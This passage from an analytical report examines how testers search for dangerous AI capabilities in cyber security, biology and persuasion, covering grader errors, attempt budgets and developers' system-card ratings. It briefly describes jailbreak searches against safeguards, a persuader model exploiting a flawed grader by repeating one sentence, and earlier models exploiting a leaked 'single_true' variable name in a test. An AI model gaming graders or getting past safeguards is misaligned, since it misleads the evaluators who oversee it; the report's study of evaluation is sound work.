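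With a perfect grader, the chance of finding at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. This is the formula used earlier for repeated attacks on a network. If *p* is 0.05, fifty attempts give a 92 per cent chance of finding a success. A tester with no grader can make the same fifty attempts but has to choose one at random, so the chance of choosing a success stays at 5 per cent.

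The formula applies to a single task and can mislead when *p* is an average over many tasks. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, its average is also 5 per cent. Fifty attempts at each task would then solve just under half of them, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model never solves.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small open model answered mathematics problems many times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 per cent after 100 attempts to 98.44 per cent after 10,000. Without an automatic grader to find the correct answers, however, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving at about 100 attempts, because they couldn't pick out correct answers that were so rare.

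### False passes

When successes are rare, most of the attempts a grader passes can be failures, even if it passes 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it will pass 45 of those successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 140 passes, or 32 per cent, are real successes.

More attempts can't raise that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance that a tester who accepts the first pass ends up with a real success:

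S = (t / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

Here *t* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and passes (0.045 in the example), and *s* is the chance that an attempt passes, whether or not it succeeds (0.14). Ten attempts give 25 per cent and fifty give 32 per cent, after which extra attempts add almost nothing.

The two kinds of grading error have very different effects, as the table shows for tasks with a 5 per cent success rate.

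| Successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 96% |

A grader that misses half the successes is still very useful if it almost never passes a failure, because the tester can make more attempts. This is why flags work so well in cyber tests. False passes do the most harm when successes are rare. If only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, only 8 per cent of the attempts that the first grader in the table passes are real successes.

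A tester could take the majority verdict of several graders. If three graders of that quality made independent mistakes, this would raise the share of passes that are real from 32 to 65 per cent. But the same grader, asked three times, may repeat its mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that, with unlimited attempts, repeated grading helps only if it reduces false passes relative to true ones.

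*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) directly tested the effect of grading errors. The researchers sampled 32 answers from a small model for each of a set of school mathematics problems, used a grader to choose one answer per problem, and then deliberately made the grader less accurate.

| Grader | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
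| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Checks only the format of the answer | 21.3% |

Reversing one verdict in ten removed more than 40 per cent of the benefit of a grader. If every problem had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 70 per cent. It was lower because the model rarely solved some problems, and most passes on those problems were false.

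The format checker also shows the risk of using a proxy measure. It measured format reliably, but format had so little to do with whether an answer was correct that choosing at random would have worked as well.

Graders in ordinary use make these mistakes too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the limited tests in programming benchmarks and ran a much more thorough set on them. Weaker models had produced more of the programs that passed the first set but failed the second. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than a strong model with one attempt. The models are now old, but the limit comes from the tests and would apply to any model that often produces plausible mistakes.

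Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if accepting a wrong program does some harm. The best number was often five or fewer, even when computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. If the harm was large enough, the best number for a weak model was zero. A novice who follows a wrong laboratory plan may lose weeks, so asking a model for more plans may not help them much.

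The researchers would have missed all this if they had scored the programs with the same tests they used to choose them. A tester who searches with a cheap grader therefore needs a separate, more accurate check for the candidate that scores highest.

### Screening by a proxy measure

Many graders give a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose a tester picks the best of *k* candidates by a proxy measure, and that the proxy and the truth are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and are linearly related) with correlation *r*. The expected gain over a random choice is

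gain = r × σ × m(k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true results and m(k) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates, m(k) is 1.63. A perfect measure therefore gains 1.63 standard deviations, while a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 gains about 0.49.

| Candidates | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
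| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the correlation between a measure's scores and true capability as an exchange rate between computing and capability. An imperfect measure requires many more candidates because the expected maximum rises slowly as more candidates are tested. With a correlation of 0.5, a tester needs about 1,000 candidates to match the gain from 12 candidates under a perfect measure, and with a correlation of 0.3, about 20 million.

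The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. This may be why the reward model for persuasion added so little to models already tuned by their developers. If the candidate replies from each model were similar, σ was small, and picking the best one would have helped little even with a perfect grader.

The formula becomes less reliable when a search finds candidates that score well for the wrong reasons. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated a grader with flaws that a search could exploit. The grader had a measured correlation of about 0.5, but it achieved only 0.32 of a perfect grader's gain from 4,096 candidates. The persuader that beat GPT-5 with simulated listeners by repeating one sentence is another example. A correlation measured on ordinary answers can't show whether such candidates exist, and a larger search is more likely to find them.

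### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

The Princeton experiments that Wei and colleagues ran in May 2025 show what a cheap search can do with an accurate grader. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that newer ones have long overtaken. The researchers removed ten broken tasks from the high school competition, used 54 of the others to improve the agent, and kept 36 for testing. The agent had an average success rate of 0.58 on the test tasks when given one attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction.

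The researchers then compared five ways to spend eight hours on one high-end chip.

| Method | What eight hours allowed |
|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Allow longer attempts | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts |
| Train on the agent's own successes | The training, then up to 3 attempts |
| Revise the agent's working procedure | The revisions, then up to 3 attempts |

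The search raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to above 0.81, for less than $36. This is about eight more of the 36 tasks. Rewriting the prompt worked best, even though it allowed fewer than half as many attempts as simple repetition. The flag check showed only that an attempt had failed, but the record of the attempt gave the model some idea why. After each failure, the model read that record and wrote down what to stop doing and what to try next.

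The agent learned from just 33 successful attempts. Five passes through them improved its results on the test tasks, but ten passes made its attempts too similar, so it gained less from repeating a task, which a single score would have hidden. The grader judged every flag correctly, but the success rate on the 54 tasks varied from run to run, which made it hard to tell whether a revision to the working procedure had helped. A search may need many attempts to compare two configurations, even with a perfect grader.

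The gain of more than 40 per cent was measured by counting a task as solved if any attempt found the flag, so it doesn't apply to a stateful target. When the agent had only one attempt, allowing it more than 40 rounds brought no further improvement, and it often got stuck repeating the same command.

### More computing for each attempt

Since then, AISI has tested much stronger models with far larger token budgets. *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the suite has few tasks that long, but the increase is large even allowing for that uncertainty.

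The token limit also affected the measured rate of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger limit. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so tests with the smaller limit underestimated their ability more.

A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the measured scores are only lower bounds on the models' maximum scores.

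AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. AISI's partner in that work, the security company Irregular, suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the spending limit on each attempt is too low for the model to finish. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again when most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a tester who wants the most successes for the money, but finding the hardest task a model can do may take a higher one.

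More computing did not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks from other fields and compared the usual token limit with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
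| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already use large limits there. More surprisingly, raising the limit more than 600-fold on HealthBench made almost no difference. According to AISI, more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools can't check its answer in these ways.

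This fits the results, but HealthBench also differs from the cyber tasks in other ways. A model may lack the medical knowledge, which longer thinking won't supply. McFadyen and colleagues mention two other possibilities: the grader may not recognise better answers, or their agent software may have been a poor fit for the benchmark. To isolate the effect of checking, a tester would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without a check.

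### Oracle feedback

McFadyen and colleagues did something close to this by varying the feedback. The models could submit many answers to each task. In one condition, they learned only that the system had saved their answer. In the other, they received oracle feedback, which on HealthBench was the number of points the answer had earned. The table shows the increase in success rate from submissions after the first.

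| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Significant effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | Yes |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | No |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | No |

Feedback probably helped most on Humanity's Last Exam because the models had no tools there and couldn't test their answers. Learning that an answer was wrong gave them a reason to try another. On TerminalBench, they could run their own programs and see many of the errors. Feedback shortened the search there, with the models making 90 per cent of their gain within 5 submissions instead of 14, but it didn't clearly increase the number of tasks they eventually solved.

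The other results are harder to interpret. On SWE-Bench Pro, the official tests may have caught mistakes that the models didn't check for. On HealthBench, the models received their total score but no list of the points they had missed, so they had little guidance on what to change. The study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, too few to rule out a useful effect.

To benefit from being told that its answer is wrong, a model must also be able to think of a different one. Without feedback, more than 90 per cent of the attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

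These experiments can't show how much feedback contributes to the cyber results, because AISI ran the cyber tasks only with oracle feedback. An attacker could realistically get such feedback, but a novice asking about biology would be less likely to.

Even the condition without feedback relied on an answer key, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

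HealthBench also shows how a noisy grader can make repetition look better than it is, since each extra attempt is another chance for a poor answer to be scored too high. Splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions solved from 50 to 78 per cent. A question counted as solved if at least one answer scored above a fixed threshold. Compared with two stronger models, the language model that graded the answers scored 17.0 per cent of them more than 0.20 too high and 18.1 per cent more than 0.20 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

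The best of ten scores is more likely to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the highest score. If the errors were independent, 84 per cent of sets of ten answers would include at least one score that was too high. The errors tended to fall on the same questions, so the real figure is probably lower, but some of the 28-point gain may still come from grading errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly passed only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the rise there from 42 to 61 per cent is much more trustworthy.

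### The same budget in each domain

Suppose a tester has $100,000 to search for the best configuration in each domain. The tester can use the sample-size formulas from the laboratory and persuasion trials, with the same power and risk of a false alarm, to calculate how many results per configuration are needed to tell two configurations apart.

A large difference here means success rates of 30 and 50 per cent, or a gap of 8 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20. Detecting it takes about 90 attempts or 100 participants per configuration. A small difference means success rates of 30 and 35 per cent, or a gap of 2 points on the same scale, and detecting it takes about 1,370 attempts or 1,600 participants per configuration.

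| Test | Price per result | Configurations, large difference | Configurations, small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school flag tasks, open model | $0.14 | 7,900 | 520 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | $10 | 111 | 7 |
| The Last Ones | $80 | 13 | 0 |
| Laboratory plans, automatic grader | $0.10 (assumed) | 11,000 | 730 |
| Laboratory plans, expert grader | $25 (assumed) | 44 | 2 |
| Laboratory trial with novices | $3,120 (partly assumed) | 0 | 0 |
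| Persuasion trial | $5 (partly assumed) | 200 | 12 |

The cyber prices are for whole attempts, since the check costs almost nothing. The first comes from Wei and colleagues, whose agent used 1.68 hours of chip time, at about $4.50 an hour, to attempt each of 54 tasks once. AISI reports that a run limited to 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, and McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for The Last Ones.

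The other prices are rougher estimates. The expert price assumes 15 minutes' work at $100 an hour, and the automatic price is a guess that includes the cost of writing the plan. The novice trial required 156 hours from each participant, and its price assumes pay of $20 an hour and excludes staff, materials and premises. The persuasion price is based on the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, and assumes a 20-minute session and an exchange rate of about $1.25 to the pound.

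On these figures, a persuasion trial can distinguish more configurations than AISI's narrow cyber tasks can, so the price of a participant is not the main obstacle. The last column is the more relevant one for persuasion, because good prompts differ so little in persuasiveness. Improving a hacking agent can produce much larger differences, as in the Princeton experiments.

The laboratory trial can't distinguish even two configurations on this budget. Detecting a large difference between them would require about 180 novices and more than $560,000 in pay. Written plans are far cheaper to grade, but the tester would learn only which configuration's plans the grader scores higher.

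Whether to use the automatic grader or the experts depends on how well each predicts laboratory success. If the automatic grader's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with laboratory success, choosing the best of 11,000 configurations would gain about 1.16 standard deviations. The experts could assess only 44 configurations, so they would need a correlation of about 0.53 to do as well. These correlations are assumptions. The automatic search would also have 11,000 chances to find a configuration that its grader wrongly scores highly.

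A search this large also produces false winners. If a tester compared 110 equally good cyber configurations with a baseline, five or six would appear different by chance. Retesting an apparent winner would cost about $900 on the narrow cyber tasks and about $8,000 in a persuasion trial designed to detect a small difference.

Cyber has a much greater advantage when a tester only wants to know whether a model can succeed at all, rather than to compare configurations. $100,000 buys 10,000 cyber runs at $10 each. Even if only one run in 1,000 succeeded, the tester would almost certainly see a success, and the flag would confirm it. The same money buys about 20,000 persuasive conversations, but no single conversation shows that the model changed someone's mind. Alternatively, it would pay 32 novices to work in a laboratory. One of them might well complete the core tasks, but that wouldn't show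 that the model had helped, because a few novices in the trial completed them with the internet alone.

Some searches have to make their attempts one after another, so more money can't remove every limit. The Princeton agent rewrote its prompt after each failure, so it could not start the next attempt until the last one had finished. Its eight hours of computing allowed up to 15 rounds. If each round required an eight-week laboratory trial, 15 rounds would take more than two years.

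## How thoroughly developers and institutes search each domain

If testers searched most where each result costs least, they would try many configurations in cyber security, fewer in persuasion and almost none in laboratory biology. Published records allow a partial test of this prediction. The main ones are system cards, in which a developer describes how it tested a new model, and safety frameworks, which list the dangers a developer tests for and the capability levels that require stronger safeguards.

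### Cyber tests up to 2025

Wei and colleagues compared how seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents had searched.

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Limit on rounds of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode benchmark (2023) | Not varied | Varied from 1 to 10 |
| NYU CTF benchmark (2024) | 5 | Not varied |
| Cybench benchmark (2024) | 3 | Not varied |
| British and American institutes' tests of o1 (2024) | 10 | Varied from 1 to 100 |
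| EnIGMA agent (2025) | Not varied | Not varied |
| OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12 | Not varied |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | Not varied |

None of the seven let the agent rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its own successes or revise its procedure. Testers could grade attempts using very few resources, but they mostly scored repeated attempts with the same configuration. Some may have tried many prompts before the runs they reported, but the comparison would not show this.

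These scores are hard to compare because the number of attempts allowed ranges from 3 to 30. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts on average has a 14 per cent chance of solving it within 3 attempts and a 79 per cent chance within 30.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much more recent and covers both cyber security and biology. The table summarizes the tests OpenAI ran itself.

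| Domain | Tests | Grader | Attempts per task | Configurations | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, automatic | Six benchmarks, five of them with 1,377 tasks in total | Programs, plus language models on two benchmarks | 5 on one benchmark, 4 on another, otherwise not disclosed | Several reasoning settings; number of prompts not disclosed | None needed |
| Cyber, supervised by experts | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Experts check the exploit | Not disclosed | One described, with up to 64 subagents | Number of experts not disclosed |
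| Biology, questions | 646 questions in four sets | Answer keys for two sets, not disclosed for the others | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Experts, for comparison scores |
| Biology, predictions | Four current tasks | Laboratory data | Not disclosed | Ordinary model and a version that does not refuse | 14 outside experts, surveyed on thresholds |
| Persuasion | None | – | – | – | – |

The cyber benchmarks contain about twice as many tasks as the biology question sets, and OpenAI also combines attempts differently. On ExploitBench, a model earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gains complete control of the program. On the virology questions, OpenAI seems to have averaged several runs instead. Astra's score of 55.78 per cent on 322 questions equals 179.6 correct answers, which a single run couldn't produce because the test gives no partial credit. Averaging makes a score more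 precise but doesn't reward a model for its best attempt.

This difference makes sense given the likely misusers in each domain, since a novice in biology is much less able than a hacker to tell which attempt is best.

Five attempts is fewer than the twelve OpenAI used for o3 in 2025, but each attempt can now be much longer. In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working exploit. Experts then found that the tested version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. OpenAI says it tried various prompts and agent software where relevant, and it treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

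Of the searches whose size OpenAI reports, the largest was for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. One part of it used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. It covered cyber and biology, and OpenAI doesn't say how the hours were divided between them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks. In cyber, they could measure how much capability survived a jailbreak by running ExploitBench with it in place. In biology, the non-profit SecureBio used a less direct check, in which a panel of language models judged whether an evasive answer amounted to a refusal.

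### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic uses some of the same cyber tests as OpenAI. For Claude Mythos 5.1, which it announced in September 2026, Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on other software, including the Firefox browser.

Anthropic's biology tests involve more people. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two uplift trials, along with red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an earlier trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of just 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The institute listed no human uplift trial for any of the other six developers it reviewed.

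By the formula used for persuasion trials, a trial with groups of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Google DeepMind has published the largest persuasion tests of the three companies. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people but gave the model only two kinds of instructions. Google DeepMind used the same methods to produce the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card. It has since published a card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Model cards* page.

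Paying 10,101 people would cost about $50,000 at the $5 per participant assumed earlier. OpenAI's 200,000 hours of computing would cost about $200,000 even at $1 an hour. A large developer can afford persuasion trials, so cost alone is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

Other developers also test persuasion alongside cyber and biological capabilities. xAI assesses harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory covers all three domains in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The widest published comparison of persuasive prompts is the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used 19 models and eight prompts. OpenAI's card does not include a comparable count of the prompts it tried on its cyber tasks.

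### How OpenAI rated Astra's biological risk

OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological risk, meaning that it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that learning practical laboratory skills is one of a novice's main obstacles, and uses four sets of questions to test that help. The last column of the table counts every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability.

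| Question set | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Faults in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Most of the thresholds correspond to a score that only about a fifth of experts exceeded. OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four, but one pass, on the tacit knowledge questions, depends on counting refusals as correct, which adds 16 right answers out of 60. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the score an upper limit on what the model might know. SecureBio instead left refused questions out of its own virology score, which was 57.8 per cent.

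Each question may be quick to score, but turning the four scores into a risk rating takes judgement. Someone has to decide which skill is the obstacle, how well the questions test it, and what score should cause concern. OpenAI calls the "High" rating precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it.

The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. To test for this, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of four kinds of laboratory experiment that others had already done, three of them with unpublished data. The tasks concerned harmless stand-ins, such as how well gene-carrying viral particles assemble. A program can compare the predictions with the measured results, so many later models can be tested without repeating the slow laboratory work.

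Astra missed all four thresholds. On the gene-carrier task, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. For the other three tasks, OpenAI based preliminary thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them is difficult. The experiments therefore give reliable answers to the prediction tasks, while experts decide how much danger a good prediction would imply.

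OpenAI also retired two older tests, partly because of flaws in how they worked. In one, some earlier versions of the model found a variable name containing "single_true", which revealed that each question had only one right answer. The other used biological prediction models as graders. OpenAI worried that improvements on it might come from copying those models' mistakes, and chose to focus on tests with more laboratory data. This is evidence that a developer may respond to a weak grader by building a better one instead of abandoning the domain.

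### How Anthropic rated its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the closely related Mythos 5, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2. It calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

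Later ratings partly rest on that judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, using Mythos 5 as a comparison. This saves work, because a model less capable than one already assessed probably doesn't need a full new investigation. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the error would carry over to the models it compares with Mythos 5. The comparison could also miss a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

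Anthropic says it believes Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but that it is uncertain about this. This wording fits a wider change in its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The evidence for Mythos Preview included automatic tests, a virology uplift trial and chemical red teaming by two experts.

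Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty a year earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of help from the model, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. This precaution doesn't establish that the model could provide that level of help.

Google DeepMind's biological assessments also rely on judgement. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes threat models built from published research, expert surveys and internal judgement, and calls the resulting estimates highly uncertain.

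Cyber ratings also need judgement, but they can draw on stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that a few days of evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, which concerns attacks on hardened real-world systems. A successful exploit against a browser is direct evidence of this ability, and biology has no equivalent result. Experts still had to decide what counts as hardened, and the security company Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

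### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in a framework for severe risks. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped the category in April 2025. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The tracked categories in Astra's system card are therefore biological and chemical risks, cyber security, and AI self-improvement.

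Under its revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A risk counts as measurable if tests can closely follow the potential for severe harm, so checkability is a formal criterion for what OpenAI tests. The removal of persuasion is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped it for being hard to measure, because persuasion might also fall short on severity or immediacy.

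Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its *Frontier Safety Framework* to cover harmful manipulation. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cyber security and machine-learning research. In September 2025, the company added a critical capability level for models with powerful manipulative abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). It said the update drew on work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says more specifically that it chose the framework's domains because early research suggested severe risk was most likely to arise there. It kept manipulation in version 3.1, published in April 2026 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

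The voluntary EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to society and fundamental rights as well as to health and security. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the same four categories and a similarly broad definition. Persuasion fits more easily into a framework that includes damage to elections or rights than into one focused mainly on mass deaths.

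The Code is harder to turn into a test. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and no ethical trial could test for such harm directly. The Google DeepMind researchers use a broader definition that treats manipulative tactics as harmful even when they fail.

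### Other explanations for uneven effort

Cyber security differs from biology and persuasion in many ways besides how easily results can be checked, so the amount of testing in each domain can't by itself show why developers chose to do that much.

Expected severity clearly affects how thoroughly developers search a domain. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. The decisive check would need laboratory work in either case, so ease of checking probably explains little of that choice. Severity also helps explain why developers invest so heavily in biology despite poor graders. It may explain the disagreement over persuasion only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge the severity of persuasion risks differently, as their different frameworks suggest they might.

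The EU Code covers all three domains, so regulation gives developers a reason to test each of them. Regulation therefore can't easily explain why OpenAI publishes many cyber tests for Astra but no persuasion test, although developers may give regulators results that they don't publish. A company's own formal thresholds don't fully determine how much it tests either. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic tested cyber capabilities even though its scaling policy set no formal threshold for them.

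Published reports are an unreliable measure of effort because developers keep some of their work secret. OpenAI developed three detailed biological scenarios and showed them to selected outside experts, but did not publish them because they could help an attacker. It also withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. A developer with a large secret biology programme could therefore publish a very similar report to one with a small programme. Secrecy explains an absence of persuasion results less convincingly, because Google DeepMind has published its testing materials.

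Ethics review restricts which harms researchers can study and may slow them down. But Google DeepMind still recruited more than 10,000 people under a review committee chaired by independent academics. Ethics review better explains why persuasion trials use invented investments and small sums of money than why a developer runs no trial.

In cyber security, the effects of commercial value and easy checking on how much developers test are harder to separate. A model that finds flaws can help customers repair their software, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that firms must weigh these benefits to defenders. Testing can also benefit the developer itself. OpenAI built one benchmark from the kinds of software used in its internal systems, partly to learn where they needed better protection, and Astra found ways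 into 10 of the benchmark's 22 targets. Biology has commercial uses too, but a working exploit gives a defender something to fix straight away. Developers might therefore test cyber capabilities extensively even if success were harder to check.

A comparison within biology avoids many of these problems. A question set and a laboratory trial can address the same threat, with the same potential severity and under the same laws, but the questions are far easier to grade. OpenAI tested Astra on hundreds of questions and relied on previous laboratory uplift studies instead of reporting a new one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that published uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as small samples and missing control groups. The paper suggests using benchmark scores to predict uplift between trials, because large human studies are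 slow.

This is fairly good evidence that easy checking affects which tests developers run within a domain, but weaker evidence about how widely they search. A developer could run the same question set on every model with a single prompt, or try hundreds of prompts and publish only the final score. Readers could distinguish these cases only if developers reported how many configurations they tried for each test, how they chose among them, and how much they spent.

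## Whether costly checking leads to understated capability

If a model scores high on cyber attacks and low on biological ones, it may really be worse at biology. Its testers may also have searched less there, because a reliable verdict costs so much more. The claim that costly checking hides capability rests on four premises:

1. A capability score is what a particular search found.
2. Testers search less deeply where checking is costly.
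3. A deeper search would have found more.
4. Someone outside the evaluation could search more deeply than the testers did.

The argument depends on all four. If each were independently 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them held would be 41 per cent.

### Is a score only what a search found?

AISI treats capability as a curve of an agent's score against the amount of computing it may use. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound. Results from trials with people also depend on how well the participants search for what the models can do, though this is harder to see. In the novice laboratory trial, participants decided what to ask the models, so the result reflects the help those people obtained in eight weeks.

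One objection is that only a genuine success gives a lower bound, because a grader that passes failures can push a score above what the model can do. A test's format can also hide a difference between models that no amount of searching would reveal. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe such a case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models virology questions with one correct option each, and both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the test's developer, later used its harder format, in which a model has to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. The question sets differed slightly, but the models probably tied on the easier format because it had reached its ceiling.

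The premise therefore holds for confirmed successes, but a score can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to search.

### Do testers search less where checking is costly?

In biology, developers run question sets far more often than laboratory trials, which supports the premise. The number of attempts per test also supports it across domains. In its comparison of developers' reports from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists 12 attempts per capture-the-flag challenge for OpenAI and 10 to 50 attempts in Google DeepMind's cyber tests. The only count it gives for a biology test is Anthropic's five attempts on long virology questions.

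This evidence is weak because five of the eight developers reported nothing about elicitation. Anthropic also revised its prompts after studying failures in its chemical and biological tests, and the institute doesn't list that step for its cyber tests. Five attempts with a carefully revised prompt may reveal more of a model's capability than fifty with a poor one.

Biology searches are very shallow if depth means the number of checks against laboratory results, because hardly anyone has tested whether different prompts or tools help novices succeed at laboratory work. A stronger objection is that testers can search widely without a laboratory by having a language model grade written plans, but those grades only measure how well a plan satisfies a rubric.

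The premise is weaker for persuasion, since large developers can afford the trials that some of them leave out.

### Would a deeper search have found more?

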